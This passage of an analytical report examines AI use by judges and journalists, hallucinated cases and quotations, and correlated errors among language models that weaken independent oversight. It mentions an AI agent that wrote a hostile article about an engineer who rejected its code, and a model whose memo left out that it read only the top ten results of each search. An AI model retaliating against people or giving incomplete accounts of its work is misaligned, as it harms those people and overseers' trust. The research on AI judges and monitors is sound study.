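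Many judges trust legal databases because they contain the text of real cases. One survey respondent wanted AI from Lexis or Westlaw "because I can trust them to find real cases." These tools retrieve documents from their databases and use them to write an answer, which should make invented cases rarer. They can still retrieve the wrong case or misstate what the court decided in the right one.

Dahl and colleagues found in 2024 that general chatbots hallucinated in 58% to 88% of responses to legal queries, according to Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*. Specialized products did better but still fell short of their makers' promises. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, cite a peer-reviewed evaluation, co-written by one of them, in which leading legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Both sets of tests date from 2024, and the products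 and their underlying models have changed since.

More recent comparisons suggest that the specialized tools have fallen behind general-purpose ones. When Ho and Martin's group asked for every crime in the US Code, Westlaw's survey tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research, and it listed 121 that do not exist. In August 2026 the group asked the Westlaw tool to compare several states' laws on open government meetings. For Pennsylvania it analysed a law on municipal pensions, and for Tennessee, which has an Open Meetings Act, it gave no answer. Claude Fable 5 also made mistakes, but its answers were clearly better for at least seven of ten states.

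One query about ten states is a small test, and Ho and Martin are arguing for courts to try general models in their own secure "sandbox." Independent comparisons are scarce, partly because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis declined to take part in other benchmarks of their products. Still, a court could easily miss errors like these, because a judge who looks up the Pennsylvania pension law will find that it exists.

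General models also leave things out. Ho and Martin had Claude Fable 5 examine how a federal agency had answered about 88,800 public comments on its decision to rescind a set of environmental rules. In 18 minutes it produced a memo with accurate page references, which they called a strikingly useful starting point. Their review of its working steps showed that it had read only the top ten results of each search, which a judge could not have known from the memo alone.

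### Invented cases in court orders

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion on June 30 in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had issued a temporary order on July 20 blocking a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. MeriTalk reported that Wingate's order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the statute and referred to declarations by four people unconnected to the lawsuit.

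In both cases the losing side found the errors. Defence lawyers listed the mistakes in the CorMedix opinion in a letter of July 22, and Mississippi's lawyers asked Wingate to clarify his order, which the court replaced within three days of issuing it. The cause took longer to emerge, and Wingate at first called the mistakes in his order "clerical". According to FedScoop, Reuters reported that a temporary assistant in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT, and Neals later confirmed it. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, then wrote to both judges. His letter to Wingate cited reporting by the news site Mississippi Today, according to News From The States.

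They replied in October. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both the chambers and the law school. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". Both judges said, in nearly identical words, that the court had released an early draft by mistake before the usual review. Both also mentioned in a footnote that their citation-checking software contains AI, although their clerks verify its work. A chambers that bans chatbots may therefore still use AI to check citations. Neals added that AI has become an unavoidable part of common research tools.

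On October 22, 2026, a federal appeals court vacated the preliminary injunction that Wingate had later issued in the Mississippi case and sent the case to a different judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

Canada may have a similar case. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported on a Quebec Superior Court judgment of more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. The defendants are appealing and allege that the judgment relies on Supreme Court of Canada decisions that do not exist. Nobody has confirmed that AI was involved, according to National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?*.

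These episodes are fairly good news about how courts and the press check one another. Opposing lawyers had a reason to read every line, and reporters and a senator got explanations that were not in the court record. But all the known failures involve invented people, quotations or cases, and they came to light because a party had the money and motive to look. One federal judge with between 3,500 and 5,500 pending cases told Jaitley and colleagues that invented citations in lawyers' briefs would probably go unnoticed unless the other side pointed them out. A misleading summary would be even harder to catch, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence of how often AI has misled a court.

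### Asking a model what a word means

Many disputes depend on the ordinary meaning of a word in a statute or contract, or how a typical reader would understand it. Judges usually rely on dictionaries and their own sense of the language. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has proposed large language models as an additional source because their training data includes vast amounts of everyday writing.

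Evidence on whether AI models can identify the ordinary meaning of legal language is mixed. Engel and McAdams asked GPT whether bicycles, skateboards and other items count as "vehicles" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park, and its answers matched those of human respondents reasonably well, as Posner and Saran recount. In another experiment, which Ho and Martin describe, models were about as good as judges at predicting the consensus meaning of phrases from real cases. But Choi found that models' answers to legal questions change with the wording of the prompt and differ from one model to the next, according to Posner and Saran (2026) in *Silicon Formalism*. A lawyer could therefore try several phrasings and show the court only the answer that helps their case. Waldon and colleagues also object that the models' training text does not represent ordinary language.

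The objection most relevant to independence is that AI companies shape the answers judges get. They choose the training text and then adjust the model with the help of paid workers, and they disclose little about either step. Ho and Martin cite ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve", which they trace to workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common. They argue that if judges treat a model as a neutral measure of meaning, some influence over the law could pass unnoticed to its developer.

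Dictionary editors make choices too, and judges already pick the dictionary they like, but a printed dictionary stays the same and both sides can open it at the same page. A company can alter its model between the hearing and the appeal without telling anyone. AI companies are also frequent defendants, while dictionary publishers are rarely parties to the cases in which judges consult their dictionaries. If a judge in a copyright suit against a chatbot's developer asked the chatbot what it means to "copy" a book, the judge would be consulting one side's product. There is no evidence that any developer has tuned a model to influence such rulings, and accidental bias seems much likelier. Ho and Martin recommend that courts test several models and prompts against human answers, which would expose a quirk in one model but not a bias that all of them share.

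### Experiments with AI as the judge

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the researcher Shivam Saran have tested AI on the last task in the list. They gave language models two exercises that other researchers had run with federal judges.

The exercise in *Judge AI* was an appeal in a war crimes case. A military commander had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether such help must be "specifically directed" at the crimes to count as aiding them. The original researchers made four versions by varying whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant, which should not affect the legal answer, and whether an earlier decision supported upholding or reversing the conviction. They gave the case to 31 judges and later to 91 law students. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 25 times on each version.

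Like the students, GPT-4o tended to follow the earlier decision and ignored the defendant's character. The judges did the reverse. When the defendant was remorseful and precedent favoured conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, the students about 91% of the time and the judges 40%. Posner and Saran then told the model to take into account that real judges feel sympathy, but the defendant's character still made no significant difference. Most of the other models they tested also behaved more like the students than the judges.

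*Silicon Formalism* used a case about a routine car accident. An injured passenger suffered $750,000 in losses such as pain and disfigurement. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Wyoming courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people lived. The designers also varied where the accident happened and which party deserved more sympathy, which made eight versions of the case.

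Sixty-one federal judges reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time. GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs, and so did Gemini 3 Pro. The judges applied the cap on compensation less often than the law required, so they were not choosing at random. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges disliked denying full compensation to a badly injured person.

The experiments do not show that AI is twice as good at judging. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, and if it allows more than one, some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate choices. In the war crimes case, the precedent was persuasive, not binding, so judges were free to depart from it. The judges also worked alone, with about an hour at most and no clerks. More fundamentally, experimenters can fix the correct answer in advance and supply a complete and accurate file. In a real case,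 the parties dispute the facts and leave things out, and people may still disagree about the right answer after the case is decided. Posner and Saran chose experiments partly to avoid this problem and partly because a model might have seen a published case in training.

The experiments also tested models working alone, while the surveyed judges use AI as an assistant. The results therefore cannot show whether a judge would decide better with GPT-5 than without it.

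GPT-4.1, an older model, applied South Dakota's standard correctly every time but never applied Wyoming's rule correctly, perhaps because it defaulted to the law of the parties' home state regardless of the instructions. The 61 judges disagreed with one another, which at least shows an appeals court that the question is open. If every court in Wyoming had relied on GPT-4.1, they would all have made the same mistake, with no conflicting rulings to alert anyone.

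### Where the rules draw the line

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff on July 31, 2025. It has not released the text and declined to share it with Bloomberg Government, but the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) summarized it in a letter to Senator Grassley. The guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, and urges extreme caution on novel legal questions. Users should verify everything AI produces, and they remain accountable for it. These are recommendations, and deciding cases is the only task they clearly warn judges not to delegate. The guidance leaves the use of AI for research and drafting to each court, which may define the tasks for which staff can use approved tools.

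California leaves even more to individual courts. Its statewide rule lets a court ban generative AI in chambers altogether, as Ho and Martin note, and requires any court that does not ban it to adopt its own policy. That binding requirement covers what judges do outside their role in deciding cases, while only an advisory standard covers their use of AI in that role.

The judiciary of England and Wales is stricter about research. The April 2025 version of its guidance accepts AI for summaries and administrative work but does not recommend it for legal research, the most common use among American federal judges, or for legal analysis.

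Colombia and Brazil have focused on the judge's own reasoning. In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled on a judge who had consulted ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's medical care. The court held that AI may assist judges but not replace their reasoning, and it accepted this use because the judge had reached the decision before consulting ChatGPT. A 2025 resolution by Brazil's National Council of Justice allows AI to help draft rulings if the judge supervises the work and settles the final text. It classifies tools that weigh evidence or apply the law to the facts as high-risk.

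All these rules depend on judges and their staff to notice and report their own lapses. Neals had already banned generative AI for research and drafting when the intern used it, and has since put the ban in writing. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft and attaches a printed copy of each case it cites. The printed copies should stop invented cases, but they will not reveal a relevant case that the tool failed to find. Litigants can do little to enforce the federal guidance, which only asks users to consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

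A total ban has drawbacks too. Ho and Martin point out that litigants will keep using AI, and that judges with no experience of it will struggle to question how a party's tool chose its search terms or sources. They also warn that judges who use personal accounts may leave a record of their thinking with an AI company that later appears before them.

In South Africa, Judge I. Opperman of the Johannesburg High Court discussed AI in the courts in a separate concurring judgment in *FJL v TGO* (2026). According to Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026), Opperman stressed that the judiciary should govern how AI systems for courts are developed, bought and used. A rule about tasks can require a judge to check what a research tool found, while control over procurement might let the court insist on knowing how often the tool is wrong before any judge relies on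 it.

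## AI in news production

Journalists seem to use AI more often than judges. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* found that 56% of 1,004 British journalists used it at work at least once a week in late 2024. Of the American federal judges who answered a survey a year later, 22% used it that often. Most newsrooms could probably publish without AI, because people do most of the reporting and writing. AI may matter more at the start of a story, when a reporter chooses what to look into and what to read, and readers cannot see its influence on those choices.

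### Where AI can change a story

Editorial control means deciding what to investigate, what is true and what to publish. In *FAccT-Checked*, a review of about 200 publications, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) add that somebody must be answerable for the result. They argue that journalists can hand these decisions to a language model without choosing to. The model is built into the software they already use and imitates the outlet's voice, so its suggestions are easy to accept as the newsroom's judgement.

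Each stage of a story involves a different decision. The last column shows how many of the British journalists used AI for related tasks at least once a month.

| Stage | What AI can change | Journalists using AI for it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Which leads a reporter pursues | 16% (generating ideas) |
| Gathering | Which documents and remarks the reporter sees | 22% (story research), 49% (transcription or captions) |
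| Checking | Which claims the newsroom accepts as true | 12% |
| Writing | What the story stresses and what it omits | 10% (first drafts), 16% (headlines and other parts) |
| Editing | Which qualifications survive | 30% (grammar and copy-editing) |
| Translating | What a quotation means in another language | 33% |

Even routine uses of AI, such as copy-editing and translation, can alter a story. An AI copy-editing tool may cut "allegedly" to shorten a sentence. A reporter who needs a translation often can't read the original, so they can't check the translation against it.

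### How widely journalists use it

The Reuters Institute counted older rule-based software as AI, so its figures would be lower for chatbots alone. But some use may also stay hidden. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks journalists said they used AI for themselves, but eighth among the tasks they said their outlet used it for. The Reuters Institute suggests that some journalists may not feel comfortable telling colleagues that they use AI this way. An editor may therefore not know which stories began with a chatbot, just as some judges did not know that their clerks were using AI.

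More journalists are using AI. Medianet's 2026 report on Australian media found that 54% of journalists used generative AI, up from 37% in 2024. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) describes a survey by Cision, a public relations software company, of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets. In that survey, 21% used no AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier. The most common uses were brainstorming angles and interview questions (48%) and research and fact-checking (43%).

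Abramo is reassured that the story itself "remains firmly in human hands". Journalists may still do the writing, but choosing the angle and the questions is a large part of editorial control. The British and Cision surveys differ too much to show how fast this use has grown.

Newsrooms rarely let AI work unsupervised. *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 448 newsrooms in 86 countries, mostly through their editors and executives. About 78% used AI for transcription and translation, and 21% to 40% used it for most other kinds of work. Ten percent had handed transcription and translation over to AI entirely, and no more than 4% had done so with any other task.

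These newsrooms would mostly pass the withdrawal test because, without AI, they would work more slowly but still have people who can report. Quartz, a business news site, might not pass. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) reports that one person was producing most of the site in October 2026, at more than 50 stories a day. In a ten-hour day, that leaves less than twelve minutes for each story, which is hardly enough time to call anyone. Without the tool, most of the site would disappear, though the public might not lose much original reporting.

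### How much published news is machine-written

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) give the best estimate of how many American newspaper articles contain AI-written text, in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and ran them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or about 9% in all.

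Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, so its error rate deserves scrutiny. The company says that Pangram wrongly flags 0.001% of human-written news articles, and an outside evaluation put its false-positive rate at 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged five. At that rate, false alarms would explain fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles. A rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with only 78% of Pangram's AI labels in a smaller sample, probably because the two programs differ in how they label text that mixes human and AI writing. The exact share of news articles that contain AI writing is therefore uncertain.

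Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 as containing AI-generated text, compared with 1.7% at larger papers. The share was 31% for articles in languages other than English, most of which were in Spanish. Weather had the highest share of any topic, at 27.7%. The share was 16.1% for science and technology, the category most likely to include news about AI, and 5.2% for crime and justice.

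Large outlets seem to use AI differently from small ones. A big paper can build a tool for its reporters, while a small one with few reporters may use AI to produce enough text to fill its pages. The Cronkite School's *A Field Report*, a catalogue of 160 AI projects at 101 news organizations, found the most activity at large national outlets, well-funded digital ones and some non-profits. Most of the projects sped up routine work, though some let reporters cover material they could not have read before.

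Newspapers seldom tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles flagged as AI-generated, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. They also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one false or unsupported claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the others. AI may not explain the whole gap, since small papers with few editors publish more of the AI-written articles, but the gap does suggest that many papers print AI text without checking it properly.

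At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, AI text appeared mainly in the opinion pages. The AI detector Pangram flagged 4.6% of their opinion pieces in the summer of 2025, against 0.7% of their news articles. It hardly ever flagged regular columnists but flagged guest writers much more often, especially politicians, executives and scientists, so much of the AI text in these papers comes from the kinds of people they report on.

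AI detectors such as Pangram examine only the published wording. If a reporter let a chatbot choose the story and summarize the evidence but then wrote every sentence alone, Pangram would correctly label the article human-written. The 9% figure is therefore weak evidence of who exercised editorial control.

### Errors that reached readers

On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about an AI agent that had written a hostile article about an engineer who had rejected its code. The story included quotations made up by an AI tool. Ars Technica retracted the story two days later, and its *Editor’s Note* (2026) acknowledged that publishing the quotations had broken the site's written policy. The site's editors reviewed recent work and found no further cases. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site dismissed the writer,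 its senior AI reporter.

A larger case came to light the following month. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor and former head of the publisher Mediahuis in Ireland, wrote a newsletter while holding a fellowship at the company, where part of his job was to explore the responsible use of AI in newsrooms. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, found AI-generated or otherwise invented quotations in 15 of the newsletter's 53 posts, according to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). One post attributed invented remarks to eight people, including the writer of the CJR article. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch, according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. He said he had summarized reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries, trusting that they were accurate.

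In a third case, Russell and colleagues found during their audit that every article they examined from a newspaper called the *Argonaut* was AI-generated, and they concluded that its reporters were invented.

A rival journalist exposed the errors in the Mediahuis case, and academics exposed those in the *Argonaut*. As with the court orders, outsiders could find these errors by checking sources. Vandermeersch's working method was more worrying than the errors themselves, because if the summaries had quoted everyone correctly but left out a report's main criticism, van den Bos would have had nothing to search for. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such mishaps in the trade publication Press Gazette, can only include errors that somebody noticed.

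### Whether newsrooms depend on their suppliers

Felix Simon, a media researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that AI gives technology companies more power over the press. News organizations already needed search engines and social networks to reach readers. If they also use AI to find, write and edit stories, they depend on technology companies to produce the news as well as to distribute it. Few publishers could afford to train their own competitive model, so the suppliers set the prices and decide how the tools change. Sorrentino and colleagues make a similar argument and add that the risk differs between large and small newsrooms.

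Outside suppliers are common. In the British survey, 57% of journalists said their outlet used only other companies' AI tools, and 9% said it used only its own. Dmitry Shishkin, an adviser to the *Future Newsrooms Study*, complains that "tools are being procured by CTOs and CMOs [technology and marketing chiefs], not editorial". But in the study itself, when Lambertini and colleagues asked whether journalists took part in decisions about technology, 228 respondents said yes and 105 said no, although most of those who answered were managers.

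Publishers reply that using a company's model does not give that company control of the news. The Associated Press says its journalists keep control of editorial judgement while AI tools scan overnight news, search government data for possible stories and help verify images. At the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, a tool called Scribe summarizes public meetings and ranks what happened at them by newsworthiness, using criteria that reporters and editors wrote. Both examples come from OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI to advance their vital missions* (2026), which is promotional, but they are plausible because an editor can ignore a ranking.

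Publishers can also switch AI suppliers, because several companies sell capable language models. They have less choice in distribution, since a newspaper cannot replace Google Search if that is where its readers are. Federal agencies that lost access to Claude mostly switched to other models within days, and a newsroom that had planned for more than one model could probably do the same. Switching would be harder for others. *Le Monde*, for instance, has built its translation style guide into its use of ChatGPT and would have to redo and retest that work, and a small paper may have nobody who could do such work.

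Simon's argument is therefore strongest when applied to AI companies as a group. A publisher can stop using one company fairly easily but may find it hard to stop using all of them, particularly if it also relies on them for licensing income or readers. Switching models also would not help a reporter who had lost the ability to find stories without AI.

### What newsroom policies leave out

Many newsrooms have written rules for AI, mostly about published content. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025) compared the policies of ten European news organizations, including the BBC, the *Guardian* and Mediahuis. A recurring rule requires a person to critically review AI output. The policies also suggest uses for AI, such as finding story ideas and sources to approach, sometimes with restrictions. Most assume that the outlet subscribes to another company's system.

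Other newsrooms have less guidance. In the British survey, 44% of journalists said their outlet had guidelines on human oversight and 42% on transparency, but only 27% said it had any on bias and fairness. Just under a third said their outlet offered training. Russell and colleagues examined flagged articles from 200 American newspapers and found that 186 of the papers had no public AI policy. Two banned AI-written content altogether, but Pangram had flagged an article in each.

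Human review works best on mistakes in the text, because an editor can check a quotation in a draft but cannot review a lead that the tool never suggested. The BBC's guidelines, as the Reuters Institute describes them, are more open to AI that supplies journalists with information or analysis than to AI that creates content for publication. That makes sense for preventing embarrassing errors, but it leaves AI use less restricted at the stage where it can affect what a journalist investigates. A rule about checking drafts also does not settle whether a reporter investigating OpenAI should use ChatGPT to prepare interview questions.

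### Finding stories about AI

A model that suggests story ideas has learned from what people have already written. If a reporter asks it for angles on an AI company, it will probably suggest familiar ones, such as job losses, copyright or energy use. A tool that searches new documents can find a problem that no one has reported, but only if the problem appears in those documents.

Employees were the main source for two important stories about AI and oversight: ProPublica's report on drafting safety rules with Gemini and CNN's report on Elsa's invented studies. An AI tool limited to published documents could hardly have found either story, because the agencies had no reason to publish their staff's complaints. Reporters learned of the complaints by talking to employees who trusted them.

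AI may be better at finding gradual change that is recorded in documents. For example, it could compare several years of federal AI inventories and identify an agency that had stopped listing a safeguard. But someone would have to request that comparison or build it into the tool. If a newsroom's criteria for newsworthiness favour conflict and sudden events, a tool that ranks documents by those criteria will favour them too. A slow decline in human review at an agency might never reach the top of the list.

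Journalists' existing sources of leads are not very independent either. In Cision's *PR Emerges as the Primary Source for Journalists in High-Pressure Newsrooms* (2026), 66% of journalists said they relied on press releases and other public relations material for story ideas. A tool that reads court filings or the minutes of public meetings could give a reporter a more independent starting point than an AI company's press release.

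OpenAI's description of Scribe gives no figure for how often the tool ranks an important development too low. The *Inquirer* could measure this by having reporters watch a sample of meetings without Scribe, list what they would pursue, and compare their lists with Scribe's ranking. For stories about AI, a newsroom could give a tool the documents available before a known scandal broke and check whether it picked out the warning signs. The test would need a model trained before the scandal, since a newer model's training data might include coverage of it.

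## When overseers and the firms they oversee share the same errors

A newspaper can make up for a regulator's mistake only if it does not make the same one. Language models pick the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance, even when different companies built them. A regulator, a newspaper and the company they are watching could therefore all miss the same problem if they all rely on such models. Simple arithmetic shows that even a modest overlap in errors removes most of the benefit of having several checks. But researchers have measured the overlap on exam questions, job applications and forecasts, not on the work of oversight bodies. They also disagree about how much of it comes from the models and how much from the difficulty of the questions.

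### What common-mode failure means

Engineers protect dangerous machinery with backups, such as a second pump that starts when the first one stops. But if both pumps run off one power cable, cutting it stops them both. A common-mode failure occurs when one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. The nuclear industry did much of the early work on such failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline for modelling them to a US reactor safety study of 1975. In the experience of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the potential for these failures often makes up a substantial part of the risk when something is wrong at a plant.

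An error made by one overseer is less serious than a shared error because another overseer can catch it. If a tired examiner overlooks a complaint, a reporter may still pick it up. Bias means erring consistently in one direction. If a regulator always goes easy on one company, a newspaper without that bias can expose the favouritism. But if the regulator and the newspaper use the same faulty scanning software, they will lose the same pages, no matter whom those pages favour.

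Bias tests can therefore miss common-mode failure. A blog post by elmerdata, *Algorithmic Monoculture*, makes this point about hiring software. A bias audit checks whether a tool treats demographic groups differently, but not how many employers use it. A tool could pass its audit at every company and still reject the same applicants everywhere.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer acts on the answer that most versions give. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. The method relies on the programs failing independently. If they do, two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs should both fail on the same run only once in a million.

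Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and checked the outputs against those of a heavily tested 28th program.

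Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in theory but gives wrong results once a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, considered only one of the two ways this can happen. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the most experienced programmer's code contained several that also appeared in other programs.

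Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places without copying each other. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Something similar could happen to AI tools if every vendor fixes the errors that users notice and complain about.

The experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what the experiment had done. The two had concluded that the method might provide less reliability than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it was useless. Butler and Finelli later argued, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification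 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment could justify the assumption for software that must almost never fail. Testing overseers on rare harms would be similarly difficult, because there would be few known examples to use.

### What overlap costs

Suppose two checkers examine the same set of problems. The first misses a share p of them and the second a share q, and r is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is:

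pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The first term, pq, is the share that both would miss by coincidence. The second is the extra share they miss because their errors fall on the same cases. If each checker misses one problem in ten, the results are:

| Error correlation (r) | Share that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

If two checkers' errors have a correlation of 1, the second checker adds nothing. At 0.5, the pair misses just over half as many problems as one checker alone, but more than five times as many as two independent checkers would.

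By the same formula, a regulator could weaken oversight by buying a better tool. Suppose the company misses 10% of problems, and the regulator's unaided staff miss 20% but make unrelated mistakes. Together they miss 2%. If the regulator switches to a tool that misses only 10% but has an error correlation of 0.5 with the company's checks, together they miss 5.5%. The switch would reduce missed problems only if the correlation were below about 0.11. For an overwhelmed agency whose staff miss half of all problems, though, the two arrangements perform almost equally well.

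The beta-factor model from safety engineering is a simpler way to treat three layers, such as a firm, its regulator and the press. It assumes that a share b of each layer's failures has a common cause that makes every layer fail at once. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* notes that it ignores the chance of several layers failing separately at the same time. If each layer misses 10% of problems (p = 0.1) and 30% of those misses have a common cause (b = 0.3), all three layers miss about 3% of problems (p × b). Three independent layers would all miss only 0.1% (p³), or thirty times fewer. A fourth independent layer would cut that to 0.01%, but adding a fourth layer exposed to the same common cause would leave the 3% almost unchanged.

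These inputs are illustrative and do not come from any real regulator or newspaper. The beta-factor model is also pessimistic, because it assumes that a common cause makes every overseer fail. But a reporter who hears about a problem from an employee is unaffected by a fault in the company's software, even if the regulator uses the same software.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice exams. In the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. In the second, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most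 with ten options, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Any comparison of accurate models has to allow for the fact that they agree a lot simply by being right. Two independent models that each score 90% will both be right on 81% of the questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore devised a measure called CAPA:

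CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is the level that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than that, and a positive value means their mistakes overlap. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both sets of questions they used, similarity rose with capability. If this trend has continued, better tools make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those errors are shared. The study cannot show whether the trend has continued, because its models are at least a year old.

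Both teams also tested models as judges of other models, the part of this research closest to oversight. A regulator might use one model to check the answers a company's chatbot gives to customers. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company.

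Goel and colleagues found that AI judges also favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on a version of the test with an answer key. Across nine judges, greater similarity was still associated with more generous scores after they controlled for accuracy. This correlation does not show that similarity caused the generosity, and they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

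Forecasting is closer to the judgement that overseers need. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. A model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that consulting all three is only slightly more informative than consulting one.

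That conclusion seems too strong, because some of the correlation is built into the measure. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, since each outcome pushes both errors in the same direction. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from forecasts on the same questions.

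Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards both the models' answers and the truth. Once Spiro allowed for the movement towards the truth, any separate influence of the models was too small to distinguish from zero. This is weak reassurance, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and because Metaculus forecasters were far more accurate than the models and so had little reason to copy them.

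Across five topics, human errors closely resembled the models' errors before ChatGPT's release but not at all afterwards. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. Five topics are too few to rely on, but if Spiro is right, an overseer who gave up AI would still make some of the same errors.

### Similar models or hard questions

Two students who both fail the hardest question in an exam have not necessarily copied from each other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection to the exam studies in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. "Monoculture" usually means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. Nikhil Garg had also worked on *Correlated Errors*.

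A reanalysis of the same kind of exam data used a method from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. It counted only the agreement that these two factors could not explain. Much of the apparent overlap disappeared, and for some pairs of models the remaining overlap was slightly negative.

That does not prove that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated, and a correlation between them appeared only when other companies' models were added. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They leave open whether the models in the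 exam data are alike.

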